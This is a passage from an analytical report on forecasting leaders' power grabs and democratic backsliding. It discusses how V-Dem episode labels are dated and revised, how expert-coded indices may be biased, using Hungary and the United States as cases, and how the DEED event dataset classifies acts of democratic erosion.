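The RoW target is the easiest to settle because the classes are published every year, and V-Dem's own forecasts use it. But many countries are close to a boundary between classes. In 2025, 13 democracies and 8 autocracies were close enough to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could have put them in the wrong group. A breakdown under the ERT rules is less likely to be recorded by mistake. For example, Zambia fell back to electoral autocracy in the 2025 RoW classes, but this did not yet count as a breakdown because the country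 had not held an election under the new conditions.

Breakdown after onset is the target that matters most to a country's people, but it is hard to model because the 84 finished episodes are spread over 120 years and only 19 of those democracies survived. It is also hard to decide when a country should enter the sample, because nobody knows in the year of the first small fall whether it will grow into an episode. A fair test would forecast breakdown only for countries whose decline had already passed 0.10 in the data available at the time.

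Onset is probably the best of the three for early warning of power grabs by leaders, even though it is labelled late. Maerz and colleagues compared the episodes that began in democracies after 1946 with lists of coups and found no association between coups and the start of a decline. Coups tended to come towards the end, and more than a third of the episodes that led to breakdown included at least one. Predicting breakdown therefore partly means predicting coups, so a model of onset should better capture what starts the decline.

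### Separating leaders from coups, legislatures and wars

Even so, many episodes are not caused by a sitting leader. The twenty countries with the largest ongoing declines in *Democracy Report 2026* include Burkina Faso, Niger and Myanmar, where soldiers seized power, and Libya, which has had a civil war and a period of divided government. They also include Peru, which has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021, only one of them directly elected to the post. Nord and colleagues say that Peru is not a case of executive aggrandizement and cite the view that its legislature is responsible.

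Sudden falls on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) are especially likely to result from coups. Since 2000, only six one-year drops have been larger than that of the United States in 2025. Five resulted from military coups and the sixth from a self-coup in Tunisia. A model that gives extra weight to steep declines would mostly learn to predict coups against leaders.

One way to separate the cases is to match episodes with a list of takeovers. Baturo and Tolstrup's list is the most suitable because it includes gradual takeovers, but it ends in 2019, and about half of the episodes under way in 2025 began after that.

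Another is to use V-Dem's indices of legislative and judicial constraints on the executive. The EDI leaves these out, so they add information that the ERT rules ignore. They cannot do the job alone, because a junta that closes parliament also removes constraints on the executive. A workable filter would combine them with facts about who was in power, and keep an episode only if:

- one leader or party governed during most of the decline, having taken office without a coup
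- no successful coup on Powell and Thyne's list accounts for most of the fall
- the legislative or judicial index fell by at least 0.05, with no overlap between the uncertainty ranges before and after (the standard Nord and colleagues use for changes in such indices).

Hungary should pass this test. Burkina Faso and Niger would fail because of their coups, and Peru because no one governed for long enough. The first condition refers to most of the decline, rather than its first year, because in cases like the United States the decline began under one president but mostly happened under the next. Kuwait would probably pass. Its emir dissolved the National Assembly in 2024 and suspended it indefinitely, which is an incumbent takeover but not executive aggrandizement, since nobody elected him. A modeller who wants only executive aggrandizement can restrict the sample to democracies.

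Some cases will stay ambiguous. Bolivia's democratic decline began under Evo Morales, who concentrated power in the presidency, and ended in breakdown in 2019, when the election was annulled and the military forced him to resign. The onset was plausibly executive-led, but it is much less clear who was responsible for the breakdown.

The third condition may also be too strict. Media censorship worsened substantially in 32 of the 44 current episodes and repression of civil society in 30, while the legislature's ability to investigate the government declined in only 20. The condition could therefore exclude a leader who silences the press but leaves a friendly parliament alone. The modeller could report results with and without this condition to show how much it affects them.

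The filter cannot recover cases that never became episodes. In the United States in 2025, the LDI fell by 0.18 and the EDI by 0.10, so a somewhat milder version of the same events could have failed to qualify as an episode under the ERT rules. Applying the rules to the LDI would catch more of these cases, but the thresholds would need rechecking because Maerz and colleagues chose them for the EDI.

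### Inputs and targets from the same experts

Forecasting models also often use V-Dem data as inputs, which can make them look better than they are. One reason is that an input may be part of the index being predicted, as when a model uses scores for government censorship of the media, a component of the EDI, to predict a fall in the EDI. Lagging the inputs by a year reduces this problem but does not remove it, because declines tend to continue.

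The indicators are also linked through the experts who rate them. Typically five or more experts rate each indicator for a country, and the same person may rate several. If some experts become more pessimistic about a government, their scores for the courts, the press and elections may all fall, whether or not all three have changed. Experts who score or revise earlier years may also be influenced by what happened next, which would make warning signs look clearer in the data than they did at the time. Researchers disagree about how serious these biases are.

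A modeller can check whether the shared experts are driving the result by training a second version without any V-Dem inputs, using variables such as income, past coups and the leader's time in office. If the second version performs about as well, the shared experts are not driving the result. If it does much worse, the cause could be bias or real early signs that only country experts notice, and the comparison alone does not show which.

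## Dating the start of a gradual power grab

Journalists can usually date a coup on the day it happens, but no one can identify the start of a gradual decline until later, because a small fall in a democracy score marks the start of an episode only if larger falls follow. It may therefore take years to find out whether a forecast of onset was right.

Another invented country shows the delay.

| Year | EDI | Total fall since 2015 | Score published in | Does that release show an onset in 2016? |
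|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.80 | – | 2016 | – |
| 2016 | 0.785 | 0.015 | 2017 | No |
| 2017 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 2018 | No |
| 2018 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 2019 | No |
| 2019 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 2020 | Yes |

The episode starts in 2016, but V-Dem's data first show this in the 2020 release. In the three releases before that, 2016 looks like an ordinary year.

### Testing a model on labels from the future

Testing a model on past years with the current dataset can give it information that nobody had at the time. Suppose a modeller trains a model on today's data for the years up to 2017 and compares its forecasts for 2018 with what happened. The training data may include a 2016 onset in one country that was identified only after 2018. If that country had just elected a president with a large majority, the model learns to treat such presidents as a warning sign. It may then do better on similar countries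 in 2018 than any real forecaster could have.

The test is also too easy because it leaves out a hard case. The modeller drops the country from the sample because, under today's labels, it was in the middle of an episode in 2018. A forecaster in 2018 would have had to give it a probability without knowing whether its score was declining or just fluctuating.

Late labels can also reverse the ranking of forecasters. Suppose that in January 2016 one forecaster gave the country a 30% chance of an onset that year and another gave it 3%. Using the 2017 to 2019 releases, the second forecaster has the better Brier score for this country (0.001 against 0.09). Using the 2020 release, the first forecaster has the better score (0.49 against 0.94).

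A fair test of a forecasting model uses the version of the data that existed on each forecast date. The modeller also has to decide how many recent years to leave out because their labels are still incomplete.

### How late the labels arrive

V-Dem's last two annual reports each named ten new autocratizers (*Democracy Report 2025*, 2025; Nord and colleagues, 2026). For these 20 countries, the median gap between the first year of decline and the year whose data put the country on the list was three and a half years. Six countries took eight years or more. Only Argentina and Guinea-Bissau qualified in their first year of decline, and qualifying that quickly requires a fall of 0.10 within the year.

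If these cases are typical, dropping the last three years of data still leaves about half of the onsets in the latest remaining year labelled as non-onsets. None of the 44 episodes under way in 2025 began in that year, so any forecast of a 2025 onset in those countries would so far look wrong.

Nord and colleagues warn that counts for recent years may rise "post-factum", because V-Dem back-dates the start of each newly recognized decline. The number of countries listed as autocratizing in 2021 rose from 48 in the 2025 report to 50 in the 2026 report. The apparent improvement since 2021, from 50 countries to 44, may therefore shrink as V-Dem recognizes more declines that had already begun by 2025.

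Revisions can also remove episodes or move their dates:

- Tanzania joined the list in 2025 as a country in continuing decline since 2015. A year later V-Dem dated the end of that decline to 2021.
- Cambodia and Croatia were among the "new" autocratizers of 2026 but had been on the list published in 2024. V-Dem removed them in 2025 because their declines seemed to have ended years earlier, then restored them.
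- Nicaragua's first year of decline moved from 2006 to 1996. Daniel Ortega returned to the presidency in 2007, so the decline appears to be closely connected with him in one vintage and to predate him by a decade in the next.
- Afghanistan's moved the other way, from 2016 to 2021, the year the Taliban took power.

A modeller looking for the causes of decline could draw different conclusions about Nicaragua and Afghanistan from reports published only a year apart.

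### The United States, 2023 to 2025

In March 2025 V-Dem reported that the United States had been below the threshold for an episode at the end of 2024. It was not even among the 20 "near misses", countries whose EDI had fallen by at least 0.05. A year later V-Dem added the country to its list of episodes and dated the start of its decline to 2024.

V-Dem's staff noticed the decline in US democracy well before their data showed it. Their March 2025 report includes an article, written six weeks into Donald Trump's second term, about what already seemed to be the fastest episode of autocratization in modern US history. The article relied on other sources because V-Dem's data stopped at the end of 2024.

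| V-Dem score for the United States | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) | 0.79 (2023) | 0.57 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

The LDI fell by 0.04 in 2024 and by 0.18 in 2025, so more than 80% of the decline came after Trump returned to office. But the onset is dated to 2024, the last full year of Joe Biden's presidency. Nord and colleagues link the early decline in freedom of expression to events in the 2024 campaign, such as Trump threatening to take away broadcasters' licenses and the owner of the *Washington Post* stopping the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris. A model that uses the onset-year leader's characteristics would therefore use Biden's.

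The choice of index also affected when the United States qualified. The score for Congress's oversight of the executive in practice dropped from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4, but the EDI excludes this and other checks on the executive. The election scores stayed fixed because 2025 was not an election year, and freedom of association hardly changed, so nearly all of the fall in the EDI came from freedom of expression. If Trump had treated Congress and the courts in the same way but left the media, universities and critics alone, the country would probably not be on the list.

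The delay therefore depends partly on when elections are held. V-Dem's experts will score the November 2026 midterms, and their scores will come out in 2027.

### Other ways to date the start

The simplest alternative is to use the date the leader takes office as the start of the power grab. That date is public at the time, and later revisions cannot change it, but it often differs from V-Dem's date.

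| Country | Leader | Took office | First year of decline (2026 report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Viktor Orbán | 2010 | 2010 |
| Argentina | Javier Milei | 2023 | 2024 |
| Mexico | Andrés Manuel López Obrador | 2018 | 2020 |
| United States | Donald Trump (second term) | 2025 | 2024 |
| El Salvador | Nayib Bukele | 2019 | 2018 |
| India | Narendra Modi | 2014 | 2009 |
| Nicaragua | Daniel Ortega | 2007 | 1996 |

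In four of the seven countries, the decline began before the leader most associated with it took office. The scores alone don't show whether the decline had earlier causes that helped the leader win, or whether the first small falls were noise that happened to precede a real decline.

The date a leader takes office is best used as the start of a period of risk rather than the start of a power grab, which most leaders never attempt. A forecaster can then estimate how likely a leader is to attempt a takeover within, say, four years, using only what was known on the first day.

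A second option is to use the date of the first recorded takeover event. This works well for sudden moves, such as the Kuwaiti emir's dissolution of the National Assembly in 2024, the same year V-Dem gives for the onset. It works less well when researchers disagree about which events count. The Cline Center labels Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election an auto-coup. If that was the first event in the United States, the start comes at least three years before V-Dem's onset date.

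When a gradual power grab uses legal steps, people may not recognize the first one until much later. *Alarm or Caution* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes how Turkey's government put its 2010 changes to the judiciary to a referendum as part of a package of 26 constitutional amendments, most of them uncontroversial. Many supporters of democracy judged each amendment separately and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Others saw the package as part of a plan and warned that the damage could be irreversible. Event lists compiled today include the referendum as an obvious early step, but a forecaster in 2010 would have had to decide which side was right.

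A third option is to use a statistical method to find the change point, the year in which a series starts to behave differently. This avoids fixed thresholds, but the estimated year can still change as later data arrive. Suppose the invented country had scored 0.80 in every year from 2009 to 2015. The simplest method fits a flat line followed by a sloping one and places the bend in the year that gives the smallest squared errors. With data up to 2018, the best fit makes 2016 the first year of decline. Adding the steep fall of 2019 moves the estimate to 2017 without any revision to earlier scores, because the earlier falls now look small by comparison.

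Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators are skeptical of dating episodes at all. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, they call the start and end points "in many respects arbitrary" and prefer to compare all countries over the same fixed period. That would avoid back-dated starts but not revised scores, and it can obscure a recent change of direction. Armenia, for example, was still more democratic in 2024 than in 2014 despite four years of decline.

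The leader's entry into office is probably the best starting date for forecasts of power grabs because it needs no hindsight. Scores and events are more useful for deciding whether a takeover followed.

### Which institutions weaken first

If leaders usually attacked the same institution first, forecasters could watch that institution instead of waiting for the overall democracy score to fall. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, looked for such a pattern in 69 episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. They compared 31 V-Dem variables in pairs to see which tended to decline first.

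They sorted the variables into three kinds of accountability. Horizontal accountability means checks by other state bodies, such as legislatures and courts. Diagonal accountability comes from the media and civil society, and vertical accountability from voters and parties. Horizontal accountability generally declined first, then diagonal and finally vertical. The political scientist Juan Linz's 1978 study of democratic breakdowns had led them to expect the media and civil society to weaken first, as governments restricted freedoms in response to extremist movements.

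That order fits the idea that leaders remove the checks on their office before interfering with elections. But other V-Dem research suggests a different order. Sato and colleagues cite a comparison of the eight most prominent autocratizers of 2010 to 2020, in which governments typically targeted the media, universities and civil society before they changed formal institutions. Nord and colleagues write that freedom of expression is often the first "domino" to fall, but in the same report they also place checks and balances among the first targets.

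The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of cases, since the larger sample covers more than a century and includes many declines that ended in coups. The dating method may matter too. If a leader weakens the legislature first, the EDI may not fall until the leader moves against the media, so a study that looks only within episodes could miss the first step.

Even if institutions weakened in a reliable order, that order would not show which declines will end in breakdown. In 2022 Sato and colleagues reported that democracy typically broke down when an episode began with weaker executive oversight, a legislature less able to investigate, or a less independent election authority. They also found few differences overall between the democracies that broke down and those that survived. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2025), in *How Autocratization Unfolds*, repeated the analysis with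 63 episodes up to 2022 and again found the sequence "remarkably similar" for both outcomes. The 2022 warning signs are not among the 2025 version's three main findings, so forecasters should give them little weight until someone tests them on new cases.

The larger problem is that both studies include only countries that later autocratized. Forecasters need to know the false-alarm rate, or how often a legislature loses influence without a wider decline following, and they cannot estimate it from these studies.

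Counts from Nord and colleagues allow a rough check of two warning signs. Between 2015 and 2025, the legislature's ability to investigate the executive worsened in 31 countries and media censorship worsened in 44. Among the 44 countries currently autocratizing, the first worsened in 20 and the second in 32 over the course of their episodes. Weaker legislative investigation therefore misses more than half of the current episodes, and worse media censorship misses about a quarter. For each sign, at least a quarter of the countries showing it are probably not in a current episode, though some, such as Turkey, may have finished one. Both counts also use declines that V-Dem has already recognized, so either sign would probably do worse as an advance warning.

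## Legal power grabs and the dispute over expert-coded indices

Executive aggrandizement is mostly legal, so deciding whether a change such as a new retirement age for judges is a reform or a power grab takes judgment. V-Dem relies on country experts for that judgment. Its data will miss real takeovers if the experts notice too little, and will show declines that never happened if they have become more pessimistic over the years.

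### Taking power without breaking the law

Varol (2015), in *Stealth Authoritarianism*, argues that leaders turned to legal methods after the Cold War because open repression had become costly. Foreign governments and campaign groups were looking for rigged counts and jailed dissidents, so leaders began to misuse laws that healthy democracies also have:

- Politicians in power sue journalists for libel instead of jailing them, which makes criticism expensive.
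- Prosecutors charge opponents with ordinary crimes such as tax offenses.
- Election laws that supposedly prevent fraud or promote stability make it harder for opponents to register voters, enter races or raise money.
- Surveillance laws against terrorism and organized crime give the government material for blackmail.
- Courts uphold the leader's measures, which makes them look legitimate.
- Limited reforms and some tolerated dissent improve the government's image.

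Varol finds some of these practices in the United States too, and would rather study practices than sort countries into democracies and autocracies. He also thinks international monitors made the problem worse by concentrating on open abuses, which gave cover to governments that avoided such abuses.

*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes a narrower group of leaders, who win an election and then use their mandate to dismantle the constitution by legal means. Scheppele takes the phrase from Javier Corrales, who used it for Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela. Chávez wrote the election rules for the assembly that drafted his new constitution, and his side won 95% of the seats with 60% of the vote.

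Her main warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions that check the leader, even when the leader claims a mandate for it. People often miss this because they expect a dictator to declare an emergency or send in tanks, while these leaders put economic pressure on their opponents. A critic may lose a job, or a newspaper may lose its advertisers, and few courts treat either as a violation of rights. The timing varies. Chávez and Viktor Orbán rewrote their countries' constitutions soon after taking office, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan governed Turkey for years before his plans became clear.

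### Hungary after 2010

Scheppele's main example is Hungary. In 2010 Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won 68% of the seats in parliament with 53% of the vote. Parliament had only one chamber and could amend the constitution with a single two-thirds vote, so Orbán could legally remove almost any limit on his own power.

| Change | Why it looked ordinary | Effect in Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| New constitution | The old one allowed changes by a two-thirds vote | Only the governing party supported it |
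| More judges on the Constitutional Court | The court also began to hear complaints from individuals, so it would have more work | Fidesz gained control of the court |
| Lower retirement age for judges | Governments often change retirement ages | Nearly half of the lower-court presidencies became vacant |
| Longer terms for heads of public bodies | Long terms can protect officials from political pressure | Fidesz appointees could outlast a change of government |
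| New parliamentary procedure | Parliaments set their own rules | Opposition members lost their chance to speak on bills or amend them |
| New electoral districts and rules | Other democracies have similar rules | Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority in 2014 with fewer votes |

Election rules that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. American politicians draw districts to favor their own party, but the districts must have nearly equal populations. Germany lets district sizes vary by up to 15% from the average, but it allocates party-list seats so that parliament matches the national vote. In Scheppele's view, a government that copies the partisan maps and the unequal districts without either safeguard can steal an election. It can also defend each rule by citing a respectable democracy that has it.

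Each change also made the others harder to undo. The Constitutional Court could have struck down the new laws, but Fidesz controlled it within three years. Party loyalists ran the election commission, the media regulator and the prosecutor's office. The EU's top court ruled against the lower retirement age for judges in 2012. Human Rights Watch reports in *Hungary* (2026) that Fidesz lifted the age limit in 2013 so that five of its preferred judges could stay on the Constitutional Court. Lowering the age for some judges and lifting it for others gave good reason to doubt that the government cared about judges' ages.

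The indices were slow to reclassify Hungary. In V-Dem's data it became an electoral autocracy only in 2018, eight years into its decline. Freedom House, a US organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, first rated it "partly free" for the same year. Scheppele considers Hungary more autocratic than democratic from the 2014 election onwards. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, uses two methods that give other dates for Hungary, 2011 to 2017 and 2009 to 2022. The two methods identify broadly the same countries, which gives him confidence in the results, but both use V-Dem scores, so a bias among V-Dem's experts would affect both.

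### Orbán's defeat and what followed

Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026, and conceded the same night. With nearly all votes counted, Péter Magyar's Tisza party had 53.6% to Fidesz's 37.8%, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban* (2026). PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) gives preliminary figures of 79.5% for turnout, a record, and 138 of the 199 seats for Tisza. Tisza's share of the seats (69%) exceeded its share of the vote by almost the same margin as Fidesz's had in 2010.

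The result counts against Scheppele's warning that voters would be unable to remove such leaders, although she also expected some of these countries to recover. An opposition can win a landslide even in an unfair election if the government is unpopular enough, so the result does not show that the election was fair.

Magyar's government then used its own two-thirds majority to change the constitution. In June it introduced a retroactive eight-year limit for prime ministers, which in practice bars Orbán from returning to the post, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. On July 13 parliament passed another amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz and its ally boycotted the vote. According to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026), its main provisions allow parliament to remove President Tamás Sulyok if he refuses to sign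 a constitutional amendment, limit members of parliament to 12 years in office, and require Constitutional Court judges to retire at 70.

Human Rights Watch had criticized the draft in June. It accepted that the government had a mandate to repair the damage done under Fidesz, but objected that the public had only five days to comment and that the government had bypassed the existing impeachment procedure. It also compared the retirement rule, which would force out the court's 70-year-old president, to Fidesz's 2011 rule.

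An expert scoring Hungary for 2026 therefore has to decide whether the government is restoring the rule of law or taking over the courts as its predecessor did. The legal technique is the same in both cases, so no simple list of facts will settle the question. V-Dem's episode data may not reflect the expert's judgment, because a small rise in the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI), which leaves out the courts, could end Hungary's episode.

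### The case that experts have become more pessimistic

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) asked whether the worldwide decline in expert scores also appears in facts that need little interpretation. They call an indicator objective if qualified experts with the same information would agree on it. Such experts would usually agree on whether the ruling party lost an election, but not on whether the election was "free and fair". Little and Meng combined several datasets on elections, parties, constitutions and attacks on journalists, most of which start in 1980.

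| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often the ruling party loses | Rose until 2000, then no clear pattern |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Fell over the whole period |
| Multiparty elections | Became much more common in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal | Flat or slightly rising in recent decades |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
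| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Attempts to evade term limits also showed no clear trend between 2000 and 2018. Little and Meng then averaged 12 indicators into an index, which kept rising slowly after 2000 while the average V-Dem and Freedom House scores fell modestly. When they weighted countries by population, their index fell from about 2018, but India and China accounted for much of the decline.

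They suggest two explanations. The first is that experts have become harsher. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are consistently strict or lenient, but it assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time. If alarming news coverage makes all of them stricter at once, the model's scores will fall as if democracy had really declined. Little and Meng show that coverage of democratic backsliding grew sharply in the 2010s, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

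The other explanation, from Varol, is that leaders have moved to methods that objective indicators miss. Little and Meng doubt that this accounts for the whole gap, because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning elections more often and by larger margins, and on average they are not.

This argument works well for the world average but less well for any single country. In Hungary the governing party lost in 2010, and Little and Meng carry each result forward until the next election. On that indicator Hungary would look healthy from 2010 to 2013, while Orbán was rewriting the constitution, though his party's 68% of the seats would count against it. Incumbents can also lose because they govern badly, so manipulation and unpopularity could rise together and leave turnover unchanged. Little and Meng raise this possibility and say they know of no evidence for it.

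They accept that Hungary and Venezuela have become less democratic, and they warn against using their index to score individual countries in individual years, so a forecaster cannot simply use it in place of V-Dem's. In their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they note that everyone in the debate agrees that backsliding is happening in at least some countries.

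### The replies

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024), ten researchers connected with V-Dem, including its founding director, Staffan Lindberg, responded to both the data and the conclusions. They describe a trade-off that every democracy index faces between covering the whole concept and limiting potential bias. Freedom House, in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), attributes the disagreement to its wider range of indicators, which includes civil liberties that election results mostly don't reflect. Most of the techniques on Varol's list, from libel suits to surveillance, would show up in civil liberties scores before they changed who wins elections.

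V-Dem also points out that a large fall in an indicator typically means that several experts independently agreed on it. This protects well against one eccentric expert, but not if all of them read the same alarming news, which is Little and Meng's concern.

Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for signs of such bias in 19 waves of surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors US democracy and to which most of them belong. Each wave typically drew 500 to 1,000 political scientists at American universities. They made four comparisons:

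- Experts who answered many surveys were no gloomier about US democracy than those who answered only a few.
- In October 2022, experts who tweeted about American democracy at least weekly rated it 66 out of 100. Twitter users who did so less often gave it 68, and non-users gave it 65.
- In 2023, 60 of 544 experts said V-Dem had invited them to score countries, and 44 had accepted. The invited group gave higher average ratings than the others to 12 of 13 countries.
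- Experts consistently rated US democracy about 10 points higher than the public did, and the gap did not shrink over time.

These results make it unlikely that V-Dem recruits unusually pessimistic political scientists. They are weaker evidence on whether political scientists as a whole have become stricter, because comparisons within the profession cannot detect a shift that all its members share. The comparison with the public helps a little, but the public may have become more pessimistic too. The surveys also began only in 2017, after the suspected bias would have started, and very few of the V-Dem experts in the sample rated the country they specialize in.

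In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to predict the expert scores from observable facts such as vote shares, turnover and the right to vote. They trained a machine-learning model on years before 2000, when worries about backsliding were unlikely to have influenced the experts, and used it to predict scores for later years. If the experts kept the same standards, the predicted and actual scores should be close.

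Weitzel and colleagues found backsliding, but it began later and was milder than some of the indices suggest. The average level of democracy had stayed flat or declined modestly at most, and Freedom House's scores did not match the recent facts. Two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed the V-Dem reply, so these findings are not an attack by V-Dem's opponents.

But the method cannot fully separate the two explanations, because it assumes that the link between observable facts and democracy has stayed the same since 2000. If leaders have learned to weaken democracy while leaving those facts unchanged, the model will predict scores that are too high, and accurate experts will look biased.

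Some of the average decline in expert scores may well come from stricter standards, but nobody has shown how much. The dispute matters less for countries with large declines, because a gradual change in standards might explain a fall of 0.02 but is unlikely to explain one of 0.20.

### The 2026 rating of the United States

The dispute became political in March 2026, when V-Dem stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy. White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales called V-Dem an "irrelevant, blatantly biased organization", according to KUOW's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds* (2026). The conservative site Liberty Nation, in *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* (2026), also blamed expert bias and noted that George Soros's Open Society Foundations provide part of V-Dem's funding. The funding may justify checking the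 scores, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

Lindberg defended the rating, saying the administration had concentrated power in the executive, overstepped laws, bypassed Congress and attacked the news media. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) supported him, arguing that executive aggrandizement had severely weakened checks and balances within a year.

According to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026), three indices fell in 2025, but by very different amounts. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) fell by 18% of its full scale, Freedom House's score by 3% and the Economist Intelligence Unit's by 2%. The other two therefore support V-Dem on the direction of the change but not on its size. Part of the difference probably comes from what each index covers, since the LDI gives a large role to checks on the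 executive.

A worldwide rise in pessimism cannot explain the American score. V-Dem's scores for Canada, France and Germany did not change in 2025, and Japan's fell by only 0.01. A bias specific to the United States is still possible. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that experts' ratings of 30 aspects of US democracy closely matched those of Democratic voters, while their agreement with Republicans dropped sharply from late 2019. Political scientists may lean towards the Democrats, or Democrats may have judged events in that period more accurately. The surveys cannot show which explanation is right, and they end in 2023.

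The comparison with the distant past is harder to defend. V-Dem's 2025 score for the United States is the lowest since 1965, when racial segregation under Jim Crow was just ending. Little and Meng had earlier criticized the Polity index for scoring the country lower after the 2016 election than in the Jim Crow era. Such comparisons are fair only if experts apply the same standards to both periods. Forecasters can mostly ignore this problem because forecasts of onset depend on changes over a few years.

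### What each error does to a forecast

Modellers use the same indices to train and test models, so errors in the scores can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose 40 takeovers really begin in 1,500 country-years, and a forecaster flags exactly those 40. Any takeover missing from the index would be counted as a false alarm.

| Data | Takeovers recorded | Base rate | Measured precision | Measured recall |
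|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40 | 2.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Experts miss 10 | 30 | 2.0% | 75% | 100% |
| Experts add 20 that did not happen | 60 | 4.0% | 100% | 67% |

Missed cases do more harm than the table suggests, because they are unlikely to be random. Experts probably overlook patient leaders with large majorities and good lawyers. A model trained on such data, like one trained on event lists that omit gradual takeovers, would assign the lowest risk where legal takeovers are most likely.

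If experts became stricter over time, the false episodes this created would mostly be borderline cases. If standards tightened by 0.005 a year, a country with a real decline of 0.08 over four years would appear to have fallen by 0.10, enough to count as an episode. These extra cases would cluster in recent years, so a model might wrongly link them to anything that increased over the same period, such as social media use. The model could still do well in an out-of-sample test because the test data would contain the same error, but it would predict leaders' actions less well than V-Dem's next release.

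The damage also depends on how people use the forecast. If experts became stricter towards every country at the same rate, the ranking of countries by risk would change little, but the probabilities would be too high. That would matter less to someone choosing which ten countries to watch than to someone who needs to know whether the risk is 3% or 6%.

A modeller can test for false alarms by removing episodes that barely reach the threshold and checking whether the results hold. Finding missed cases requires a source other than the scores. Records of specific events can help, though *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Democratic Erosion, 2025) cautions that they can be hard to combine into comparisons between countries.

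## Event records of democratic erosion and term-limit evasion

Expert scores come out once a year and summarize a government's conduct in a few numbers. Event records list individual acts, such as a law that adds judges to a constitutional court, with the date and the type of official responsible. Researchers can use these records to check the scores and perhaps to notice a power grab earlier.

Term limits deserve separate treatment because the constitution fixes the date by which a president must leave. A forecaster can therefore list the leaders who might try to stay, years before any of them acts.

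### How DEED classifies an attack on courts, media or elections

The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED) began in 2018 as a class project led by the political scientist Jessica Gottlieb. Students at several universities write country case studies, and trained coders break them into separate events, according to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's DEED page. For version 7, student fellows also coded Freedom House's annual country reports from 2000 onwards.

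The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED v7 Dataset Release* (2025) reports that the dataset roughly quadrupled, from 5,985 events to 23,421 in 156 countries. The project's website and codebook give 22,507 events in 152 countries for the same version, so users should say which file they downloaded. The events run from 2000 to 2023.

Coders sort events into four types: precursors, which often come before erosion; symptoms, which are erosion itself; resistance, which is pushback by citizens or institutions; and events that destabilize an autocracy. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook* (2025) gives rules for telling precursors from symptoms.

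| Area | Precursor | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Attacking judges verbally, or getting around a single ruling | Packing a court, or changing judges' terms |
| Media | Slanting coverage without owning or repressing outlets | Jailing journalists, closing outlets, or buying them for the state |
| Elections | Fraud, voter suppression, unequal districts | Rules or institutions that give the government a lasting advantage |
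| Time in office | Staying on by postponing an election | Changing or abolishing the term limit |

The codebook counts verbal attacks on courts as precursors, but not changes to the courts themselves. Jair Bolsonaro's 2021 threat to respond to Brazil's Supreme Court outside the limits of the constitution was therefore a precursor. The rule for elections is different. Falsified results count as a precursor even though they may be the most serious thing a government does to an election, so a precursor is not always an early event. The category also includes events that no politician chose, such as the codebook's examples of Hurricane Katrina and a fall in Botswana's diamond revenue.

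A modeller studying power grabs by leaders should therefore select events by category and by the official responsible, instead of counting all precursors. Version 7 of the dataset allows this because coders recorded an actor and a target for every event. The actor matters even for media repression, the most common symptom, because coders also use that label when criminals attack journalists. The codebook includes the example of a Mexican crime reporter murdered in 2006 after writing about the local drug trade.

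Precursors outnumber symptoms in democracies, while the reverse is true in autocracies. This pattern fits the idea that leaders attack institutions verbally before they change them. But it comes from comparing different countries, so it does not show that precursors lead to symptoms within the same country.

### Uneven coverage and missing zeros

Some countries have more recorded events because more students wrote about them. The Consortium warns that a lack of recent events may only mean that nobody has coded the country lately, and it publishes the last year coded and the number of case studies so users can check. Twenty countries have not yet been fully coded.

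The selection of countries can also bias a model. Early versions of DEED covered only countries that were already backsliding, and students choosing a case study have good reason to pick a country known for trouble. A model trained on their case studies could learn that recorded events predict decline, when in fact the decline led students to record the events. Event identifiers show whether an entry came from a case study or a Freedom House report, so a modeller can run the analysis on the Freedom House events alone. But those events are a poor basis for predicting Freedom House's own ratings, because its analysts produce both the reports and the ratings.

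Coders also have to decide what counts as erosion. The codebook lists Spain's imposition of direct rule on Catalonia as an example of reduced regional autonomy, and France's use of soldiers to guard stations and schools after the 2015–16 terrorist attacks as an example of militarized government. Many people would consider both measures legitimate. Several coders reviewed each event in version 7, which should catch factual mistakes but cannot settle disagreements about whether such measures are erosion.

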